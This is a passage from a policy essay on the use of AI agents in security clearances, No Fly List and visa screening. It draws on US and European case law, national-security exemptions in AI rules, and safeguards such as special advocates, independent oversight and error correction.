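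Small error rates also add up. If an agent takes *k* steps and gets each one wrong with probability *e*, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*, assuming the mistakes are independent. With 20 steps and a 2% error rate, about a third of all packages would contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as a misspelled street name. In the engineer's case, however, the mistakes were not independent, because every later step relied on the first match.

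Some steps can settle a matter before an analyst opens the package. If the AI closes an alert as low-risk, probably nobody will look at it again, which mainly endangers security. If it finds a possible issue in a new application, the applicant may lose the chance to start work quickly. Based on incomplete data from agencies, the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers can start before their final decision. In its latest figures, a preliminary decision for a high-risk position took an average of 24 days, while the full process took about five months. An applicant generally cannot appeal the lack of an interim clearance, and an employer might not wait for the final decision.

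The analyst therefore needs to see the matches the agent rejected as well as those it accepted. DCSA should also have people check a random sample of the cases the AI closed or diverted. The simplest safeguard is to ask the engineer about the loan before anyone rates the case, since she already knows her own credit history.

### Nobody has good figures for the current process

To find out whether AI improves vetting, DCSA would need to know how well vetting works now. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found serious faults in the data that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses to oversee clearances. Auditors examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 63% were either inaccurate (118) or incomplete (73).

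The figures on speed were worse, with 36 of 42 inaccurate. Most of the mistakes came from DCSA. It was told to set aside the slowest 10% of cases and average the rest, but it also removed the slowest 10% from each phase, so its averages were too low. For example, it reported that the General Services Administration took 28 days to start a case, when the correct figure was 36. DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 until it changed the calculation for fiscal 2025, and the error affected figures for 95% of clearances across the government.

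GAO was checking statistics and could not verify whether the underlying case records were accurate, so its findings do not mean that 63% of people's files contain errors. But a claim that AI has cut "months to hours" is hard to assess if the agency mismeasured how long the work took before AI.

The bigger gap is that ODNI officials told GAO they use the data they collect to assess progress only on speed, not quality. An AI tool that made vetting faster but wrongly refused more people could therefore look like a success. DCSA's plan aims to "prove the quality" behind its faster work, but its only numerical targets for trust decisions are for time. DCSA must also replace its old computer systems, and the new one has been in development since 2016, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

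### What courts will review

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer who ran a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secrets because of alleged Communist associations in the 1940s, which he attributed to his former wife and her friends. He lost his $18,000-a-year job and became a draftsman on $4,700 a year. The officials who heard his case relied on confidential reports that he never saw, and they apparently had not questioned the informants or investigators.

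In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court said that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed." That principle fits AI vetting well, but the holding was narrower. The Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution required disclosure in clearance cases. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that authorized a clearance program and gave contractors' employees a right to reasons and a hearing, with exceptions for some secret evidence and informants.

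The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy proposed to deny him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed, and his past drinking problems. It gave him written reasons, and he replied that he had misunderstood the form and had not had a drinking problem for three years. The Navy refused the clearance and dismissed him before his appeal was decided.

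Egan then asked the board that hears federal employees' appeals to examine the Navy's reasons. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to distrust him. The Court said that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that an outside body cannot decide "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error" in predicting a person's conduct.

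Egan's case was about what Congress had authorized the board to do. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that officials have since stretched the ruling to claim broad presidential power over national security. The opinion allows Congress to provide for more review, so it could require independent checks of AI used in clearance decisions.

The Court's reasoning also applies poorly to AI. It deferred to the Navy because people with "the necessary expertise in protecting classified information" must make these predictions. An AI model that discards half the evidence has not been shown to have that expertise. The government could reply that its experts chose the model and an official signed the decision, and a court might well accept this. But an agency that has never measured the model's error rate can hardly decide what margin of error is acceptable.

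Four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court allowed a constitutional challenge to a CIA dismissal in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The agency had dismissed a technician after he told it that he was gay. The law let the director dismiss any employee when he considered it advisable in the national interest, and the Court held that judges could not review whether this judgment was reasonable. But they could hear the technician's claim that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims.

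It is less clear how far *Webster* helps someone who loses a clearance. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider constitutional claims by an FBI employee whose clearance the agency had revoked after polygraph tests. A person who suspects an AI tool penalized them for their ethnicity may therefore struggle to get a judge to hear the claim, let alone find out how the tool works.

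### A wrong form and nine years on watchlists

Courts have been more willing to intervene over the No Fly List, which stops people from boarding flights because the government suspects they pose a terrorist threat. Being on the list interferes with a freedom to travel that everyone has.

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, and held her for about two hours. The State Department revoked her student visa later that month, after she had flown home. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, arguing that much of the evidence was secret.

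Ibrahim was arrested because an FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and marked the boxes the opposite way from what was intended, which put her on the No Fly List. The agent learned of the mistake only when lawyers asked about it in 2013. The government conceded that she was not a threat to national security. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* that officials had violated due process. He wrote that false information can spread between government databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away," and ordered officials to trace the error through their databases and correct it.

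No AI was involved, and skill at predicting terrorism would not have caught the mistake. Someone had to compare the form with what the agent had meant. An AI system that received Ibrahim's entry from another database would probably have treated it as reliable evidence, and it might have counted each agency's copy as an additional source.

### What changed for people on the No Fly List

In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), 13 US citizens and permanent residents challenged the government's complaints process for the No Fly List. People barred from flying could submit an inquiry, but the reply neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* test and found a high risk of error, because people could not correct information they did not know about. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give them reasons they could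 respond to and consider their evidence.

The government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. In 2015 it introduced a new process that lets citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding learn whether they are on the list. They may also receive an unclassified summary of the reasons and can reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. There is no live hearing, and the summary may omit the most important evidence.

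A federal appeals court upheld this process for the remaining plaintiffs in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). It improves on a letter that gave no information, but its usefulness depends on how much the summary reveals. A person can do little to answer "You associated with a known extremist," but if the summary includes a name and a date, they might be able to show that they were at work in another city.

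Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan in 2010, told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 without explaining why, then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The government later declared that it would not put him back on the list "based on the currently available information."

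In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that removing Yonas Fikre from the No Fly List was not enough to end his lawsuit. The government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same conduct, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, and his claims returned to the lower courts. The ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid judicial review by quietly deleting one person's entry. The same argument should apply if an agency clears someone its AI has flagged but leaves the AI unchanged, since the next search could flag that person again.

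### What is known about AI screening of visa holders

In August 2025 the US State Department said that more than 55 million visa holders were subject to continuous vetting. In December 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications from people who want to stay in the country, announced a new vetting center in Atlanta that would use AI. Neither statement included an error rate or a description of what happens after the software flags someone.

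Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of students on visas, looking for people who appeared to support Hamas. Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke." In October 2025 three labor unions challenged the government's monitoring of visa holders' online speech in *United Auto Workers v. Department of State*. Their complaint alleges that officials use AI and other automated tools to find views they dislike.

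Testimony in other cases describes simpler methods. At the trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, an immigration enforcement official said analysts had worked from more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling concerned the officials' purpose, so it would also apply if an AI agent had compiled the names.

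The clearest evidence of mass screening comes from *Patel v. Lyons*, also in 2025. Officials told the court that they had checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against a national crime database and found about 6,400 matches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement then ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their status, including that of Akshar Patel, a student in Texas who had once faced a reckless driving charge that was later dropped. The agency restored the records after judges in many states issued emergency orders.

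Simple database matching was enough to cause this harm. The database did not reliably distinguish convictions from dropped charges, and officials acted on thousands of matches within weeks. An AI agent told to look for dismissals could have helped by finding that the court had dismissed Patel's charge.

### What a visa holder can contest

A person's rights depend heavily on where they are. Someone outside the United States usually cannot challenge a visa refusal in court. When a refusal affects a US citizen's rights, judges generally check only that the government gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, without examining the evidence for it. Federal law also lets officials withhold the reason when they refuse a visa on criminal or security grounds.

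*Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) shows how little recourse people can have after a visa refusal. A consular officer refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, a US citizen, and cited only a legal provision about unlawful activity. Almost three years later, during the couple's lawsuit, the government disclosed that it believed he belonged to the MS-13 gang. He denied it, and an expert for the couple said his tattoos had nothing to do with gangs. The Supreme Court held that Muñoz had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so it did not examine the evidence.

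The couple would have been in the same position if an AI tool had misread the tattoos. A wrong social media match is just as hard to contest, because applicants who don't know an account counted against them can't point out that it belongs to someone else.

People already in the country have more protection. They normally get a hearing before an immigration judge if the government tries to deport them, and the students in *Patel* were able to sue over their records. But the State Department can revoke a visa at almost any time, and courts can review the revocation only in limited circumstances, such as when it is the sole ground for deportation.

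Much of this could improve without new rights. A consular officer can ask an applicant, "Is this your account, and what did you mean by this post?" The post is already public, so asking reveals little except that someone read it. The officer should see the full conversation in the original language, because a joke or a quotation can look like a threat when a single sentence is translated out of context.

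### Why trust is harder to check than eligibility

An agency can test an AI agent on the warehouse worker's claim because a careful reviewer can establish the correct answer, but no reviewer can establish whether the engineer can be trusted. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court accepted a description of clearance decisions as "an inexact science at best," and adjudicators at two agencies may properly disagree about the same person. Past decisions are also a poor standard, because adjudicators may all have been too suspicious of the same people.

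Confirmed cases are also rare. If an agency tested its tool on 20 known spies and it flagged 16, the measured detection rate would be 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Those 20 are the spies who got caught, and a tool trained to recognize them may miss spies who behave differently. As with rare fraud, most of the people the tool flags will be innocent.

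An agency that grants clearances or visas sees only how the people it approves behave afterward. Suppose it clears 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and two of the 9,000 later leak secrets. It doesn't know what the other 1,000 would have done. If it always refuses applicants with close relatives in a certain country, none of them can show that the rule was wrong by serving for 20 years without incident. A model trained on these outcomes would learn nothing about the people the agency refuses, and one trained on the agency's past decisions would copy the rule.

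When files are secret, the people they describe can't check them, though they are the most likely to notice a mistake. An applicant would know at once that a loan in her file is not hers, while an investigator might need weeks to find out. In the later stages of *Latif*, a lawsuit over the No Fly List, Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that the government had no scientifically tested way to predict who would commit terrorism. Government lawyers could not easily prove him wrong, because stopping someone from flying also prevents any attack that would confirm the prediction.

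Security officials can reasonably argue that they may act on weaker evidence than a benefits office would need, because one missed attacker can kill hundreds of people. That is a good argument for a low threshold of suspicion, but it does not excuse acting on a false fact. Putting the wrong student on a list makes nobody safer and takes up an investigator's time.

Most trust decisions also rest on factual questions that have a right answer, such as who borrowed the money, whether a court dropped the charge and which box the agent meant to tick. An agency can take a random sample of its decisions, including refusals, and have people check these facts against the original documents. It can also change only the applicant's name or birthplace and see whether the AI's rating changes. Finally, it can have two adjudicators decide the same case separately to see how much the result depends on who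 handles it.

An agency can also check its refusals by comparing the later records of people who won their appeals with those of people it cleared at once. Those who win are not typical of everyone refused, since they had stronger cases or better lawyers. But if several hundred of them served for ten years with no more incidents than their colleagues, the agency would have good reason to doubt its initial judgments that they were too risky.

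## Keeping safeguards where national security exemptions apply

An agency that relies on secret evidence can still check whether it has identified the right person, recorded the right debt or ticked the right box on a form. The rules for its software determine whether it must make these checks, and many of those rules do not cover national security work.

### Exemptions by system, agency and purpose

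An exemption may depend on the computer system, the agency or the purpose of the work. Two invented cases show why this matters. In the first, the engineer's clearance file contains a stranger's unpaid loan. In the second, a retired man in Ohio receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for older and disabled people with little money. SSI generally stops after 30 days abroad. The man gave his phone to his nephew last year, and it has been in Jordan since March. An AI agent at an intelligence agency links the phone to the man, and the agency tells the Social Security Administration.

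One of the two exemptions in OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI is for AI in a national security system. NIST's *national security system* gives the legal definition, which includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions and systems protected at all times because their information is classified. Routine personnel software does not count as mission-critical, but it still qualifies if it is always under classified protection, because the exclusion in OpenJurist's text of the definition limits only the mission-critical category. An agency could therefore escape OMB's rules by moving a vetting tool to a classified network.

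Under the other exemption, intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven minimum practices for any system, although OMB encourages them to. DCSA, which handles most clearances, is not an intelligence agency, and OMB presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact. The practices should therefore apply if DCSA uses an unclassified tool to vet job applicants and the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. But the public might never hear of the tool, because the Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses.

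The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whether a public body or a company does the work (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The Act applies again if someone uses the system for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, wrote a broader exemption into its AI convention. The convention requires governments to make sure people can get enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially influenced. But governments need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, even if those activities also serve other purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket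 exemption." Governments are still expected to respect international human rights law in these activities, but that law already binds them. The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The table applies each exemption to the two cases, and treats them as European cases for the last two rows.

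| Exemption | Depends on | The engineer's clearance | The SSI check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB: national security systems | The system | Exempt if the tool is part of a classified system | The phone match is exempt; the benefits office's own software normally is not |
| OMB: intelligence agencies | The agency | Exempt at the CIA, not at DCSA | The phone match is exempt; the decision to stop payments is not |
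| EU AI Act | Exclusive purpose | Probably exempt if the tool does only security vetting | The benefits software is not exempt, and the intelligence tool may lose its exemption |
| Council of Europe convention | A link to national security interests | Exempt if the government chooses | The government could argue that the match is exempt, but hardly the decision to stop payments |

The SSI case shows a gap in the American rules. The Social Security Administration could test its own software thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the mistake happened at an agency that did not have to follow OMB's practices. As with any other database match, the benefits office should confirm the match before stopping payments, using evidence it can show the man at a *Goldberg* hearing.

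An exemption based on purpose is better than one based on which agency is acting, but it is harder to apply. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis published on Verfassungsblog, argues that the EU's exception conflicts with earlier case law and that national security is difficult to separate from public security. In 2020, the CJEU held that a government cannot escape EU privacy law just by saying that a measure protects national security. A counterterrorism unit that does both police and intelligence work could describe the same search as either.

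### What the United States required until June 2026

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for AI in national security systems. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued in October 2024, prohibited agencies from using AI to make the final determination of a person's immigration status or admission to the country. It also prohibited profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

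The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" whether someone is labeled a known or suspected terrorist or an insider threat (a trusted person who may do harm from within), and the label could affect their freedom, job or immigration status. This presumption was broader than OMB's "principal basis" test and could cover an agent that only chose which documents an analyst read.

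Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to reduce the risk that staff would rely too much on the AI. If the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

Federal employees, service members and people with a federal job offer had extra protection. If AI informed an adverse employment decision about them, including one about access to classified information, their agency had to tell them so and offer human review where practicable. These rules would have covered the engineer if she had an offer from the Navy, but not if she worked for a contractor. A traveler whom an agency labeled a terrorist had no right to notice, only a complaints procedure.

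Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other officials. They had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. Waivers could not permit the prohibited uses.

The framework gave nobody a right to sue, and its ban on final immigration decisions by AI did not apply to an immigration office's ordinary software. Its practices were due to start in April 2025, but the requirement alone does not show that agencies followed them. Still, it required someone inside each agency to ask whether a terrorist label from an AI system was reliable enough to use.

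### What NSPM-11 changed

On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the basis for the framework, and its "associated guidance." The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for these systems, to issue a replacement policy within 90 days. The policy should be as consistent as possible with OMB's ordinary AI rules, "to the extent appropriate." The president also ordered a classified annex.

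The deadline for both was September 3. The memorandum did not require anyone to publish the policy, and no public version appears to exist as of early December 2026. Officials may have finished it and kept it internal. Until they release it, nobody outside government can tell whether an agency must still test an AI system before using it to label someone a terrorist.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires cybersecurity for national security systems to match or exceed the requirements for other federal systems. NSPM-11 sets a less firm standard for protecting people. It could have required safeguards for the people whom national security systems assess to match or exceed those for people whom other federal systems assess.

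NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, holds commanders and agency heads accountable, and calls for rigorous testing. But it defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions," and Robodebt's averaging software could have met that definition. Tests of a system that labels people as terrorists must also measure how often the label is false.

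EPIC, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "provides no such framework to protect fundamental rights." It also objected that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country.

Two former national security officials were more favorable. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen says the government is treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in actual policy. Horowitz's view is persuasive for military AI, where both administrations wanted commanders to remain responsible, but less so for decisions about individuals. An employee who loses access to secrets needs to know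 that AI played a part, and a commander's accountability to the president does not provide that information.

Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved. Nguyen would write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, and Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry them out. Legislation would also be harder to withdraw than the 2024 protections, which a presidential memorandum ended in one sentence.

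In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### A prohibition that one official can waive

The Department of Homeland Security handles immigration, border control and terrorism cases, so its internal rules affect many people whom the government may consider a risk. Its updated AI directive took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department kept its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or for improper predictions of people's future behavior. But its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including a prohibition.

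Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that this requirement would restrain an official who wanted to grant one.

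That doubt is stronger while the government-wide policy for national security systems is not public. The department may have good reasons for some exceptions, because no drafter can foresee every emergency. The 2024 framework allowed for such emergencies but limited the risk with a time limit, prompt reporting and a public count of waivers.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. The agency says it will assess any AI in that work under the directive. A false positive rate of 1% among a million innocent people would produce 10,000 wrong flags.

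### Why governments want secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is to protect sources. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court wrote that even a small chance of disclosure could cause sources to "close up like a clam." An informant in another country may refuse to talk after seeing what happened to another source. Even a detail that seems harmless may reveal a source to someone who knows who attended a particular meeting.

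NSPM-11 argues from the need for speed, saying that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and calling for tools for "time-sensitive" missions. Urgency is a good reason to let officials stop a suspected attacker first and explain later. It is a weak reason when a clearance takes five months to decide, or when the government can continue an SSI payment while it asks the man where he lives.

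Adversaries can also learn from explanations. If officials reveal that buying a one-way ticket with cash leads to questioning, a terrorist group will buy return tickets by card. This is a reason to keep the exact criteria secret, but the person affected usually learns the result anyway. Someone who cannot board a plane knows that something is wrong. A group could test a watchlist by sending several members to the airport.

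In 1948 the United States refused entry to Ellen Knauff, the German wife of an American veteran, on secret evidence and without a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1950. In his dissent, Justice Robert Jackson made the classic objection to secret evidence, that secrecy protects informers who are "malevolent," "misinformed," "meddlesome" or "corrupt." Knauff received a hearing in 1951. The immigration appeals board found no substantial evidence against her, and the government let her in.

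An AI agent that mistranslates a message can do as much damage as an informer who is wrong, and such errors accumulate if nobody can object. Suppose an agency adds 100 wrong entries to a list each month. If none are removed, the list has 6,000 wrong entries after five years. If objections and internal checks remove 10% of them every month, the number levels off at about 1,000. In general, the number approaches *n* / *r*, where *n* is the number of wrong entries added each month and *r* is the share removed each month. Secrecy lowers *r*, so any substitute for people's own objections has to raise it.

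### Telling people the essence of the case

A summary can often tell a person what he is accused of without revealing the source. The benefits office could write to the man in Ohio, "We have information that you have lived outside the United States since March." He could reply with pharmacy receipts and a note from his doctor, without learning that the information came from a phone. A letter that said only "You no longer meet a residence condition" would protect the source equally well but help him much less.

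European courts have made some summaries compulsory. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for 15 years when the government refused to let him return in 2006, citing public security. A tribunal upheld the refusal but kept its main reasons secret. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the CJEU held that the government must convince a judge that disclosure would really harm state security. Even then, the person must be told the essence of the grounds, though the evidence can remain secret. If the government withholds material without a valid reason, the judge must ignore it.

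Britain's highest court had applied a similar rule in 2009 to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European Court of Human Rights required it, and warned that the rule "may well destroy the system of control orders." The government dropped some orders rather than disclose more, but the system survived until Parliament replaced it two years later, so the rule did less damage than he feared.

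A clearance holder may be told less about the government's case. Kashif Tariq, a British immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. When he claimed discrimination, the UK Supreme Court held in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) that he had no absolute right to a summary of the secret case, partly because his liberty was not at stake. Requiring less disclosure when liberty is not at stake is understandable, but someone who loses a career because of a relative still has good reason to know who that relative is.

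In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Treasury had violated due process when it froze an Oregon charity's assets on partly secret evidence. The court said officials should have considered an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity still lost on that point because the court decided that better procedures would not have changed the result.

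### What happened when a court demanded evidence

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent 11 years on a United Nations sanctions list that linked him to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets in 2001 without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the CJEU annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had received no reasons and no effective review.

The European Commission then gave Kadi a short summary from the UN and kept his assets frozen, so he sued again. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the Court held that judges must check whether at least one stated reason is detailed enough and has a factual basis. The EU could ask judges to consider secret evidence without showing it to him, but it had to give them some evidence. One allegation was too vague to answer, and the authorities had no evidence to support the others.

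By then the UN had removed him, after its Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post dates from 2009, reviewed his case. Such reviews have led the UN to remove dozens of names.

An agency that uses an AI agent could repeat the Commission's mistake. The agent might turn another agency's three-line allegation into a fluent page of reasons without adding any evidence. A judge should therefore ask for the documents behind each claim.

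### Lawyers who can see what the person cannot

In 1997, Britain introduced special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence, argue that the government should disclose more of it, and challenge the rest in a closed hearing. Their main weakness is that they generally cannot discuss the case with the person affected after seeing the secret evidence, unless the court permits it. The engineer's advocate, for example, could challenge the bank record but could not ask her whether she had ever banked there.

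Canada's experience shows that the arrangement can work. Its Supreme Court struck down a system of secret hearings for noncitizens in 2007, and Parliament added special advocates the following year. Hassan Almrei, a Syrian refugee, had spent more than seven years in detention as an alleged security threat. In 2009, after special advocates tested the secret evidence, a federal judge found the allegation unreasonable. The judge also found that the government had not properly reviewed its files for information in Almrei's favor.

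Canada's intelligence service used to destroy its officers' notes after they wrote their reports. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service must keep them, because judges could not otherwise check whether the reports were accurate. An agency that saves only its AI agent's summary, and not the messages or translations behind it, creates the same problem.

Special advocates would also need technical help. British special advocates have complained for years that they have no practical way to call expert evidence. An advocate challenging an AI assessment needs a security-cleared expert who can inspect the decision record and rerun the case without a disputed entry. Without that help, the advocate can dispute the conclusion but can't find a false match that led to it.

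### When a judge hears only the government

A closed hearing with no advocate is cheaper and protects secrets better, but it relies on the government to point out weaknesses in its own case. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves US surveillance for intelligence purposes, normally hears only from government lawyers. It approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The department conceded that at least two of the applications lacked a sufficient basis.

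The inspector general then looked at 29 other FBI applications. The files meant to support the facts were missing for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors, with an average of about 20 issues each. The review showed that judges had received many statements that nobody had checked properly, even though the FBI already had a procedure for checking them. The department later told the court that very few of the errors were material, so the review did not show that most of the surveillance was unjustified.

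Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government or explain technology, mostly in cases that raise new or significant legal issues. A case that depends on an AI agent's untested judgment should qualify, but a routine case that names the wrong person might not.

### Inspectors and boards that can look at every file

An inspector general can find mistakes that no advocate would see, because the inspector can compare many cases and does not need a complaint to begin. But inspectors usually cannot reverse a decision about an individual, and their reports may come years later. The Carter Page report, for example, appeared more than three years after the first application.

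Inspectors general also depend on political protection. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, shows what such a body can achieve and how easily it can stop working. In 2014 it examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It had access to classified files but could not identify one counterterrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. In January 2025 the president removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needed for official action.

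An oversight body for AI decisions would need a budget and membership that the agencies it checks cannot control. It should also be able to draw a random sample of decisions, order an agency to suspend a tool, and send an individual's case back for review. If it could not send cases back, inspectors could discover that an engineer was denied a clearance because of someone else's debt and still be unable to have her case reviewed.

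### What the EU Court required of passenger screening

Rules can also limit the software before it flags anyone. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national units, which search it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The case concerned policing and public security, so the governments could not avoid EU law by invoking national security.

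The directive lets the units compare passengers with criteria set in advance. The Court held that this rules out self-learning AI that can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention and review. It also warned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the result.

In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches found that at least five in six of the people identified were false positives. The Court therefore required an individual human review of every match, under clear and objective criteria. If the reviewer and the software disagree, authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. They must also keep records so that others can check whether the processing was lawful.

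The Court also compromised on secrecy. During the administrative process, passengers need not see the exact criteria, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passengers must be able to see them too, except where that would threaten state security.

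It is uncertain how the ruling would apply to an agent built on a language model. Such a model does not necessarily learn from each passenger, so it may not be "self-learning" in the Court's sense. But an agent that reads booking notes and decides for itself what looks suspicious is not applying criteria set in advance, even if its model never changes. A government could use an agent more safely to check matches, for example by finding that a passenger and a suspect have different birthplaces. The ruling interprets one directive and does not ban AI from security work in general.

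### Three duties in three settings

How much an agency can disclose depends on what is secret. In a partly classified case, the agency can tell the person the decision and the essence of the reasons while withholding some evidence. In a fully classified case, the government will not confirm that it made a decision.

Few adverse decisions belong in the fully classified group. The engineer knows that she did not get a clearance, and the man in Ohio will notice when his payment does not arrive. The government can keep a source secret in both cases, but it has no good reason to conceal the result. If it cannot tell the man the essence of the case against him, it should keep paying him until it finds evidence it can use openly. A decision to watch someone secretly is different, because telling them could defeat its purpose.

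Secrecy limits what the affected person can see, but people with security clearance can still check the facts. The duty to correct errors should therefore change less than any other safeguard when a national security exemption applies. Officials also need to check more cases on their own initiative when the affected person is less able to object.

| Duty | Ordinary case | Partly classified case | Fully classified case |
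|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Notice, access to the file, and a hearing before an official who can change the result | The person answers the summary; a special advocate challenges the secret evidence before a judge | Anyone may complain without proving that a decision exists; a special advocate and a judge test the whole case |
| Explanation | A statement of reasons with the facts, rule and evidence, and the AI agent's role | The essence of every decisive ground, all unclassified evidence, and the AI agent's role unless a judge agrees to withhold it | A full statement of reasons for the judge and special advocate; notice to the person once secrecy is no longer necessary |
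| Error correction | Random checks, a search for similar mistakes, and repayment of losses | The same checks by cleared staff, with corrections sent to every agency that received the false information | The same checks and corrections, plus regular random samples by an independent body that can order changes |
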